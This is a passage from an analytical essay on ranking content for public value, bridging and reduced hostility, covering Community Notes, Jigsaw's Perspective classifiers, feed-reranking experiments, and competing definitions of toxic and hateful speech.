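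This is good evidence that broadcasters don't always have to lose viewing to gain diversity or coverage. But Hauck and colleagues compared different methods, whereas the trade-off between viewing and public value depends on what happens when a broadcaster keeps the same method and gives public value more weight. Once ARD has adopted the best method available, increasing diversity further could still reduce viewing.

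ZDF's early results also look encouraging. Grün reports that the automated slots on its personalised "stage" showed 150 different items a day and drew many clicks for their position on the page. However, clicks on one part of a page can replace clicks on another, so total viewing may not have increased.

Promoting public value reduced usage at Facebook, where people opened the app less often when the company demoted posts that were "bad for the world". Meta has dropped some of its demotions for low-quality content. A commercial platform has an obvious reason to stop when usage falls. The decision is harder for a public broadcaster because universality is part of its remit. Losing viewers also reduces its public value, especially if those who leave watch the least news.

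Short tests may overstate how much engagement a more varied selection loses if variety keeps people interested over the years. Broadcasters have a plausible reason to hope it does, but researchers have found this difficult to demonstrate.

### The charge of paternalism

Critics object that ranking by public value is paternalistic. The viewer in the example wants a talent show, but the broadcaster offers a report on council budgets because its staff think adults ought to watch more such reports. The staff may also mistake their own tastes for the public good. Editors tend to be more educated than their audience, and might give opera a high V and a popular soap opera a low one, even if the soap opera teaches more people about domestic abuse.

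The usual reply is that giving public value zero weight is also a choice. Leaving V out of the formula gives the same order as setting λ to 0. The system then ranks the budget report as if its benefit to the people who cross the bridge were worth nothing, and somebody at the broadcaster is responsible for that ranking. The broadcaster cannot avoid the decision by turning off its recommender either, because an editor would then have to decide what goes on the front page. BBC staff acknowledge in *Recommenders With Values* that amplifying content may significantly influence society in the UK and beyond.

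This reply is correct, but its supporters sometimes overstate what it proves. It shows that a weight of zero needs a justification, as any other weight does, without showing that 0.15 is better. A platform could defend zero by arguing that it has no special knowledge of what is good for society, or that users should decide how to direct their own attention.

The broadcaster might promote the budget report because watching it would be good for the viewer, in which case the charge of paternalism applies. It might also promote the report because an informed electorate benefits other people. It is then asking the viewer to give up a little enjoyment for others, which is closer to a tax than to paternalism. Demoting a false election date is even easier to defend, because it protects people from losing their vote.

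There is some evidence that users want feeds to take other people's interests into account. When X users set the weights for their own feeds, they tended to promote posts about other people's welfare. A broadcaster that offered viewers such a control would be harder to accuse of paternalism, although probably few people would use it.

Calling public value a kind of tax raises the question of who has the authority to impose it. Public broadcasters have a legal remit that private platforms lack. Legal authority is also risky, because a government could press a broadcaster to treat favourable coverage as a public good. Google's concern for trust in public institutions also needs careful handling, because an accurate report that a court takes bribes has great public value even though it reduces trust in the court. Google avoids this problem by telling raters to penalise claims that lack reasonable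 evidence, but raters then have to judge the evidence, which is difficult when a scandal has just emerged.

*To Nudge or To Remain Neutral*, a thesis on public media, rejects commercially driven personalisation because it limits people's autonomy and undermines public media's democratic role. It accepts recommenders built around public values if they meet conditions on transparency, manipulation and governance. Labelling the budget report as an editor's choice would help with transparency, and keeping the talent show easy to find would help avoid manipulation. ZDF already explains its algorithms and metrics on a public website and aims to be open there about their weaknesses. A viewer who thinks ZDF chose the wrong metrics can at least see them and argue for others.

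## Ranking for bridging and against hostility

Broadcasters can ask editors which programmes serve the public. A social platform has too many posts for that, and many users would object if its staff promoted political posts according to their own opinions. One alternative is to rank for bridging. A post is bridging if people who usually disagree both approve of it, or if it has traits that researchers think ease division, such as compassion. The first criterion is computed from people's ratings and the second from the text of the post.

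### Computing bridging from approval

The best-known bridging system selects fact-checks. In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply published the notes with the highest average rating, the political side with more raters could decide what appeared. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the programme's original title, therefore sets out a model that splits each rating into parts:

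rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The constant μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater term iᵤ is higher for generous raters, and the note term iₙ is higher for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor by the note's. This product raises the predicted rating when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ.

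A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. It receives no information about the raters' politics, but it gives two raters similar factors if they tend to rate the same notes in the same way. X then uses only the note term to decide what to publish. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if its term is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Any other note needs more ratings.

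Suppose the constant is 0.30, all raters are equally generous (so their rater terms are zero), and they belong to two camps with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1. These are invented values for two notes:

| Note | Note term | Note's viewpoint factor | Rating from camp +1 | Rating from camp −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

If 90 of note A's 100 raters come from the first camp, its average rating is 0.87. Note B has equal numbers of raters from each camp and an average of 0.75. Ranking by average rating would put A first, but X would publish only B, because the model attributes much of A's high average to who rated it.

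The fitting process also penalises large values, and it penalises the rater and note terms five times as heavily as the viewpoint factors. When a note's ratings could reflect either its quality or its politics, the model therefore leans towards politics. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that every note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings that hold its note term near zero. After k real ratings, note B's term would be roughly

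0.45 × k / (k + 9)

This gives 0.31 after 20 ratings and reaches 0.40 only after 72. The caution protects X against publishing notes based on a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also delays good notes. *Needs More Ratings* examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed all the other main tests and found that a third of them would qualify if they received more ratings of the same quality.

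Another limitation is that X gives each rater and note only one viewpoint factor. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X does this to avoid overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern) and that X expects to add more factors as the data grow. With a single factor, the model can represent only the main division among raters. If that division is between left and right, a note could win support from both even if people on one side of a foreign war found it badly unfair.

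X publishes the code and the ratings, so anyone can reproduce its decisions, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out.

Ranking a whole feed this way is harder. Stray and colleagues note that Meta has used approval from differing groups as a signal for ranking comments. But in a feed, people mostly see posts from accounts they follow, so a typical political post may get few reactions from the other side. A like is also weaker evidence of a post's value than a rating that a note is helpful. People of all parties like photos of puppies, so a feed that rewarded only shared approval might consist mostly of such posts.

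### Computing bridging from the text

The other method looks for bridging traits in the text of a post. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, added classifiers for such traits to Perspective, its widely used service for scoring the toxicity of comments. The developers trained them on human ratings of 11,973 online comments. One classifier looks for curiosity, such as a question asked to understand another person better. Others look for reasoning, personal stories, compassion, respect and affinity (a reference to shared interests or outlooks).

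Stray and colleagues tested two ranking formulas that use these classifiers. The first averages the six traits:

bridging = (reasoning + personal story + affinity + compassion + respect + curiosity) / 6

The second subtracts hostile and manipulative traits:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The toxicity part averages the scores for toxicity, identity attacks, insults and threats. The persuasion part averages the scores for fearmongering and stereotyping with a third score, which is the average of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation.

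Consider two invented comments on the library closure. One person writes: "My mother learned English in that library. Could it stay open two days a week?" Another writes: "She promised in May to keep it open and voted in June to close it. She lied to us. It's a disgrace." With made-up but plausible classifier scores, the results might be:

| Comment | Bridging | Persuasion | Toxicity | First formula | Second formula |
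|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's English | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Broken promise | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Classifiers can score a post before anyone has reacted to it, whereas the Community Notes method needs dozens of ratings first. But somebody has to choose which traits to score, and a classifier may detect something other than the trait in its name. Stray and colleagues dropped Jigsaw's "nuance" classifier because it mostly responded to comment length, and the profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive comments.

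### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the largest public test of these ideas. Stray and colleagues recruited American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and asked them to install a browser extension. The extension sent the top posts in each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and covered the presidential election.

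The main sample was 9,386 people. The researchers randomly assigned some to a control group that kept the platform's ranking and the rest to one of five alternatives, which they called rankers:

- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by the first formula above.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the second formula.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
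- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed, and chose topics similar to what the person already saw.

*Diverse Approval* combines the two ways of computing bridging. It defines bridging by approval, but uses the language model to predict that approval instead of asking Republicans and Democrats to rate the posts. The model scores each post from 1 to 5 for an average member of each party, and the lower score counts. A post with a 5 and a 2 therefore ranks below a post with two 3s. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against real people's opinions.

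The main outcome was an index of affective polarization. It combined a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with questions about how comfortable they were having friends from each party. A second index covered recent experiences on the platforms, including whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. A dagger marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

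| Ranker | Polarization (standard deviations) | Quality of experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
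| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Reported for all five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Together, the rankers reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and the other side shrank by 1.5 degrees, but this result is less certain than the one for the whole index because it is significant only at the 10% level. Participants seemed to become slightly warmer towards their opponents and slightly cooler towards their own side, though neither change was significant by itself.

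All five estimates point towards less polarization, but only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had significant effects individually. This doesn't show that those two work better than the other three, because all the estimates are imprecise, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart.

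The effects on use are harder to interpret. Participants spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, and the researchers don't know why. The reported totals for time are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. A simple average of all five rankers gives an increase on X of 0.13 minutes a day, less than half the reported 0.32, so I would treat the 0.32 as a result for those two rankers. *Diverse Approval* clearly reduced time on X.

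People also reported worse experiences, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Both added posts from accounts that participants had not chosen to follow, and political news can be depressing. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. *Add News*, which was meant to improve news knowledge, did not do so either.

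The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed them the ordinary feeds. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey in January 2025. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so dropouts probably did not cause the difference between them. But those who remained may respond to a new feed differently from people who uninstall such software within days.

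Jigsaw was one of several funders, and some of its staff are among the paper's authors. It partly funded the two rankers that used its classifiers. The research team had selected these two itself, while the other three won places in a peer-reviewed competition. Two of the five rankers had a significant effect, and one of those used Jigsaw's classifiers. The researchers had registered their main outcomes and the pooled analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

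### Moving hostile posts on X

A platform can concentrate on demoting divisive posts instead of promoting good ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and reported the results in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). *Science* published the final version in November 2025, but the more detailed figures below come from the 2024 version.

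A language model first picked out the political posts in each feed. It then checked them for eight attitudes:

1. animosity towards the other party
2. support for undemocratic practices
3. support for partisan violence
4. support for undemocratic candidates
5. opposition to cooperation between the parties
6. distrust of other people
7. a wish to keep a social distance from the other party's supporters
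8. biased judgment of politically charged facts

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) says the tool looked for posts such as calls for violence against the other party's supporters or for jailing them. Before the intervention, about a third of the political posts that participants saw met the test, and these made up 10.6% of everything in their feeds.

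Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. All participants saw their normal feeds for three days, then a browser extension changed the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 participants, it pushed all hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 participants, it took hostile posts that matched the person's own politics from other participants' feeds and inserted them, which increased exposure by 23%.

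People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. People who saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Each result is only just significant, but the two experiments support each other because showing fewer and more hostile posts changed feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

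Short surveys in the feed also measured emotions on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants shown fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger and almost 4 points less sadness, and those shown more hostile posts reported similar increases. None of these changes appeared in the survey after the experiment, so the effects on mood were probably short-lived.

The effect on engagement is uncertain. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article about the Science version, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the 2024 figures, users with cleaner feeds liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group, so the two accounts may differ mainly on whether the drop was statistically significant.

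### How large the effects are

Both teams compare their results with the long-term rise in American polarization. Stray and colleagues say that the gap on the thermometer has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.1-degree change with three years of growth. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes the effects sound bigger than they are because the yearly change is so small. The average gap in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was about 40 degrees, and the rankers removed less than 4% of it.

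The two results also use different measures. The 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found is a change in warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. If about half of that change came from people cooling towards their own side, as the separate estimates suggest, participants warmed to their opponents by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect Piccardi and colleagues found.

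This difference is not surprising. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser, so their extension could alter nearly all of what participants saw there, whereas the Prosocial Ranking Challenge altered only part of people's social media use. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and surveyed them the day after the experiment ended.

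Nobody has followed people for long enough to know how these effects develop. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello said they might fade or build up. The effects in the six-month experiment were no larger than those of the seven-day intervention, which gives some reason to doubt that they build up quickly. But the experiment used different rankers, so the comparison is weak.

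The Meta experiments from 2020 are also a reason for caution. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the uncivil language people saw but had no measurable effect on affective polarization. A likely explanation is that most uncivil language has little to do with parties. Swearing about a football referee, for example, is uncivil but doesn't give people a reason to dislike the other party. Piccardi and colleagues targeted posts that attack political opponents or democratic rules, which are more likely to affect how people feel about the other party. Another possible explanation is that Facebook in 2020 worked differently from X in 2024. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, in a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, warn against assuming that findings about one platform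 or year apply to another.

### Would a whole platform change more?

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, because the ranking would also cover phones, people who became less polarized would share less polarizing material, and journalists, politicians and other prominent posters would adapt to the new incentives.

We can put a rough limit on the first effect. Participants had to report doing at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of use that the ranking covers, extending it to phones would multiply it by at most 3.3. The reduction in polarization would rise from 0.027 to no more than 0.09 standard deviations, still less than half the conventional threshold for a small effect. A much larger effect would have to come from changes in what people share and write.

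Such changes are plausible. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that posters learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge and the X study, like the Meta experiments, changed too few readers' feeds to measure this.

Campaigns might also game the classifier. Once they learned that personal stories and questions raise a post's score, they could present the same attacks in those forms. A campaign could ask, "As a mother, I'm just wondering why they hate our children?", and the classifier might score it as curiosity. Community Notes is harder to fool with wording alone, since a note has to win over people on the other side.

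The best test would be to randomise whole communities, such as cities or language groups, so that posters and readers in each faced the same ranking. Only a platform could easily run it. Meanwhile, members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source ranking software for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders offer their own feeds. One such feed, MySky, gives weight to whether a post seems constructive. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that MySky had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. This shows some demand for such feeds but provides little evidence about their effects, because people who choose a constructive feed probably differ from those who don't.

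### Justified anger

Reducing hostility can also silence people who have good reason to be angry. Jigsaw's classifiers define moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration towards people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards. This definition covers both a politician's outrage over a scandal they made up and a tenant's anger at a landlord who ignored a gas leak. The classifier's only input is the text, so it can't be used to check whether the accusation is true. In the library example, the comment about the broken promise lost its place partly because its tone was angry, although it gave readers the most useful information about the councillor's record.

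The direct penalty for outrage in that formula is small. A comment with the maximum score for moral outrage loses one eighteenth of a point. But Stray and colleagues found that the classifiers for outrage, scapegoating and alienation tended to give high scores to the same comments. If all three give the maximum score, the comment loses a sixth of a point, which cancels a perfect score for reasoning.

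The rule that Piccardi and colleagues used is narrower. A post that is merely furious with a politician shouldn't meet it, because a hostile post needs at least four of the eight attitudes. But someone whose rights are threatened by a party might reach four by expressing animosity towards it, rejecting compromise, distrusting its supporters and wanting nothing to do with them. Whether a democracy should want fewer people to read such a post depends on whether the threat is real, and the rule doesn't test that.

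Ranking by approval has a similar weakness. If one side refuses to accept a fact, an accurate note about it may never win enough support from both sides. A small minority can have particular trouble, because the main division among raters may be between two larger groups that both ignore its complaints.

Supporters of these rankings reply that they don't want to abolish conflict. Stray and colleagues say they want to make it constructive, and Tech and Social Cohesion says that anger and strong disagreement can be constructive. I think this is the right aim, but a classifier can still penalise a justified complaint. Chenyan Jia, who co-led the X study, offers a different defence in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, saying that the researchers removed nothing, partly because they were wary of censorship. But they moved the posts so far down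 that people saw 91% fewer of them, which weakens this defence.

A better reply is that engagement-based ranking already determines how much anger people see. The Twitter audit found that this ranking showed people angrier tweets than a newest-first feed did, and the ranking did not check whether the anger was justified. A platform that stops giving anger extra reach is not necessarily suppressing it. The objection is much stronger against a ranking that pushes angry posts below where they would appear in a newest-first feed.

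The case for demoting a type of content also depends on the platform's goal. People can intensely dislike the other party and still accept election results, and scholars disagree about whether affective polarization leads to support for violence or undemocratic conduct. The six-month experiment slightly reduced polarization but did not significantly change support for political violence. If the goal is to prevent violence, demoting threats and calls for violence is easier to justify than demoting outrage.

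No experiment has shown that a penalty for moral outrage is necessary. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* penalised nine traits at once, so its result doesn't show which penalties mattered, and it wasn't significantly better than *Uprank Bridging*, which had none. A platform could test the formula with and without the outrage penalty while keeping the penalties for threats and identity attacks. *Add News* reduced polarisation by about as much without demoting or removing any angry posts, although its users reported worse experiences.

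## What counts as toxic or harmful

A penalty for toxicity can apply to threats, outrage or swearing, depending on how the platform defines "toxic". Platforms, researchers and courts also use words such as "hateful", "abusive" and "dangerous" for overlapping sets of comments. Most of their definitions are based on one of five things: the comment's effect on the conversation, the people it attacks, the risk of violence, the law, or the reactions of the people who see it.

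### Five kinds of definition

The best-known definition of toxicity based on a comment's effect comes from Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Both a racist insult and a sneer at someone's spelling can meet this definition.

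Other definitions depend on who or what is being attacked. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy bans direct attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation. Concepts and institutions get much less protection, so users may generally insult a religion but not its followers. Meta allows people to quote slurs to condemn them, or to use slurs about themselves, if their intention is clear.

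Defining hate speech by its target leaves many choices open. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) list five in *Hate Speech Criteria*: which groups count, whether attacks on a society's dominant group count, whether it matters who is speaking, what ties the abuse to the group, and what consequences the words might have. For example, "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but they would call it hate speech only if something like a slur linked it to the person's group. They compared 20 English hate speech datasets and found that none of the definitions mentioned the speaker, although the speaker's identity often separates a reclaimed slur from an attack.

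Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy defines harmful content by its risk, banning threats that could lead to violence offline. For a veiled threat, Meta requires both a signal in the message, such as a hint that the writer knows someone's route to work, and a signal from the context, such as a report by the target or confirmation from local experts that the words could lead to imminent violence.

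The Dangerous Speech Project, founded by the researcher Susan Benesch, uses a broader test, under which speech is dangerous if it can increase the risk that its audience will condone or join in violence against another group. Such speech may express fear instead of hatred, as when a politician falsely warns that a minority is planning an attack. The project says nobody can identify dangerous speech from the words alone, because the danger also depends on the speaker, the audience, the medium and the social setting.

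Legal definitions of hate speech vary by country. An international definition, quoted in a US Holocaust Memorial Museum seminar report, covers "national, racial or religious hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". Dutch law also covers insults to a group, but gives politicians extra latitude in public debate. Belgian law protects people on the basis of their language, which Dutch law does not. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hate speech. A platform that removed only illegal posts would therefore need different rules in each country and leave up much that its users consider abusive.

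The last approach is to let users decide. X's ranking formula does this when it subtracts points for a predicted report, since X doesn't have to define what is wrong with the post. But users disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call comments toxic. Tuning a classifier to each person's judgments improved its accuracy by 86% on average. A platform can use these personal definitions to help choose what to hide from one reader, but not what to remove for everyone.

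### Four comments and five definitions

Suppose these four comments appear under the post about the library closure:

1. To a friend who has collected a thousand signatures: "You clever bastard!"
2. "With the greatest respect, the library would be more pleasant without the [ethnic slur]."
3. To the councillor: "You lied to us. You're a disgrace and you should resign."
4. To the councillor: "I see you walk home through the park at six. It's so quiet there."

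The table applies each definition as its text is worded, though a moderator could reasonably dispute some of the answers.

| Definition | 1. Friendly swearing | 2. Polite slur | 3. Angry reply | 4. Veiled threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the conversation (Perspective) | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the councillor takes the hint |
| Target (Meta on hateful conduct) | No | Yes | No | No |
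| Risk of violence (Meta on violence) | No | No | No | Yes, if she reports it or local expertise confirms the danger |
| Law (Dutch hate speech law) | No | Probably, as a group insult | No | No, but it may be another crime |
| Users' reports | Only if a stranger objects | If a reader objects | If she or her supporters object | If she reports it |

The slur is the clearest case under three of the definitions, despite its polite wording. The violence policy doesn't cover it because it isn't a threat. It may also go unreported if only people who share the writer's prejudice see the comment.

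Perspective's definition of toxicity refers to "someone" leaving, which could mean the councillor, a bystander or a typical reader. Whether the angry reply counts as toxic depends on whose departure matters. The councillor might stop reading the thread while ten residents with the same complaint join in.

The veiled threat contains no rude words and mentions no group. The same sentence would be small talk if the councillor's husband had written it. A classifier given only the text cannot distinguish the two, and even a human moderator would need to know who wrote the sentence.

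Meta can deal with both the slur and the threat because it has a separate policy for each. A platform that relies on a single toxicity score has to rate all four comments on one scale, and may penalise the friend's joke more heavily than the threat.

### Harm, offence and dignity

These definitions draw on older arguments about when a society may restrict speech. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. His example was the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor. He thought people should be free to publish it in the press, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house, where it is much more likely to lead to violence.

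Definitions by risk follow this reasoning, and they are hard to apply to millions of posts because circumstances change. In *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered a video from Sambalpur in India. A majority of the Board agreed with Meta that the post was a credible threat, given the violence in the area at the time. But Meta had added the video to a bank that automatically finds copies, and over the following months it removed many identical videos as threats, even though the danger might have passed.

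The opposite error is mistaking a style for a threat. In *UK DRILL MUSIC* (2022), the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of a rap track that the company had treated as a veiled threat after a request from London's police.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought Mill's principle was too narrow. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he describes a bus passenger surrounded by people doing disgusting but harmless things, and argues that the law may sometimes protect the passenger. The law should consider how strong, lasting and widespread the offence is, and how easily people can avoid it. It should weigh this against the value of the conduct and whether the conduct could happen elsewhere. Feinberg gave little weight to unusual sensitivities. He also held that an opinion can never be offensive enough to justify a ban, although the manner of expressing it sometimes can.

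On this view, the friend's swear word hardly matters, and readers can scroll past it. If a comment is only offensive, helping people avoid it makes more sense than removing it. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes a tool that Jigsaw built for this, called Tune. This browser extension had a dial that let people choose how much toxicity they saw on sites such as YouTube and Reddit.

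Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that hate speech laws should protect people's dignity, not their feelings. By dignity he means a person's standing as an equal member of society. In a decent society, people can go to work or to the library without expecting others to treat them as outcasts. Hate speech weakens that assurance and shows other bigots that people share their views. The polite slur does this despite its tone, but the angry reply doesn't, because it criticises what the councillor did in office.

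Waldron's argument can justify removing a post even if it leads to no violence and nobody complains. But the harm is hard to prove, because one comment rarely changes anyone's standing and the damage builds up over many. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a democracy can fairly impose its laws, including laws against discrimination, only on people who have had the chance to speak against them.

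Meta's *Community Standards* list safety and dignity among the company's values, and these roughly match its policies on violence and hateful conduct. But Meta justifies the hateful conduct policy by saying that people speak more freely when they don't feel attacked for who they are. That is close to the concern behind Perspective, that people will leave a discussion, though the two companies' definitions are very different.

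### Who bears the cost of civility

Mill raised an objection that applies to definitions of toxicity based on rudeness. He doubted that anyone could say where fair discussion ends, because people take offence "whenever the attack is telling and powerful". He also noticed that people condemn invective mainly when it targets the prevailing opinion. People with unpopular views therefore have to choose their words carefully to get a hearing, while the majority can abuse them freely. Mill thought the worst offences in debate were suppressing facts and misrepresenting opponents, which people can do politely.

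In *If Only Chancellor Wise Read John Stuart Mill…*, the political theorist Corey Robin (2015) used this passage to respond to the chancellor of the University of Illinois. The university had withdrawn a job offer from Steven Salaita, a professor who had posted angry tweets about Israel's war in Gaza. In the library case, the councillor can announce the closure in mild official language, while the residents who will lose their library have a reason to shout.

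Automated scoring can also penalize people who aren't angry at all. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German, in which Perspective was much more likely to rate a text as toxic if its author wrote "as a Black person" or "as a gay". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, reports that it also flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, but missed much of the hatred directed at minorities, especially when it was implicit. Some of these errors come from the examples and labels Jigsaw used to train Perspective, not from its definition of toxicity.

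The reply to Mill's objection is that abuse silences people too. Jigsaw cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. A platform without civility rules also favours speakers who can stand abuse or never attract it. The objection is strongest against rules that penalise rudeness in general, whereas a rule against slurs and threats would leave the residents free to call the councillor a disgrace.

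A platform could also treat attacks on powerful groups more leniently than attacks on weaker ones. Khurana and colleagues note that words aimed at groups without power can have far worse consequences. Four of the 20 datasets they reviewed counted only attacks on non-dominant groups. Dutch law doesn't make this distinction. A global platform would struggle to apply it, because a group that dominates one country may be a persecuted minority in another.

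### How Perspective spread

Perspective's origins help explain its definition. According to Rieder and Skop, the idea came from a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world. Jigsaw concluded that abuse was driving people out of conversations. In 2017 it launched Perspective as a free API, which lets other companies' software submit a comment and receive scores for it.

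Besides toxicity, Perspective offers scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language. These could separate most of the sample comments by marking the friend's joke as profanity, the slur as an identity attack and the angry reply as an insult. According to the documentation for the *perspective package*, software that researchers use with the service, the severe toxicity score is much less sensitive to friendly swearing. The documentation defines a threat as an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence, which the writer of the comment about the park carefully hides. But Hartmann and colleagues observe that later work usually kept only the general toxicity score.

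Jigsaw built another set of scores from 16 million comments that the New York Times had moderated since 2007. One predicts whether a Times moderator would reject a comment, and others flag it as incoherent or insubstantial. Rieder and Skop learned that other news sites used the rejection score to promote good discussion, so those sites were partly adopting the Times's standards.

Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. Coral, a commenting system that used Perspective, served nearly 50 publishers in 12 countries and warned people before they posted something that might break the rules. Jigsaw advised against using the scores to moderate comments without human review.

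Researchers adopted it as well, because it was free, fast and available in 18 languages. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 18 were critiques of the tool itself. They sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison point for other toxicity or hate speech classifiers | 83 |
| Testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
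| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |

Researchers test a language model for toxicity by giving it the beginnings of sentences, letting it write the rest and scoring the results with Perspective. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for the service, says in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used it to evaluate their models. Developers can also score the training text and remove whatever looks toxic. Vasserman warned that they can easily remove too much, because people in often-harassed groups discuss their identities in the same places where others abuse them. A model trained on the remaining text may be unable to talk about those identities.

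Using Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to test the trained model can hide Perspective's mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flags a dialect as toxic. The developer removes text in that dialect, so the trained model rarely produces it. Perspective then gives the model a good score, partly because the dialect rarely appears in its output. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. A developer could detect the problem with labels from people who speak the dialect, but not by running Perspective again.

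### Claims beyond what the tool could support

Hartmann and colleagues first criticize Jigsaw's definition, which assumes that toxicity makes people leave. In the browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, however, hiding toxic posts made people spend less time on Facebook. Other research found that toxic conversations on Twitter produced larger reply trees. These findings don't quite refute the definition, since total activity can rise while the person under attack leaves. But they show that the effect depends on the reader, so a single score for the text can't capture it.

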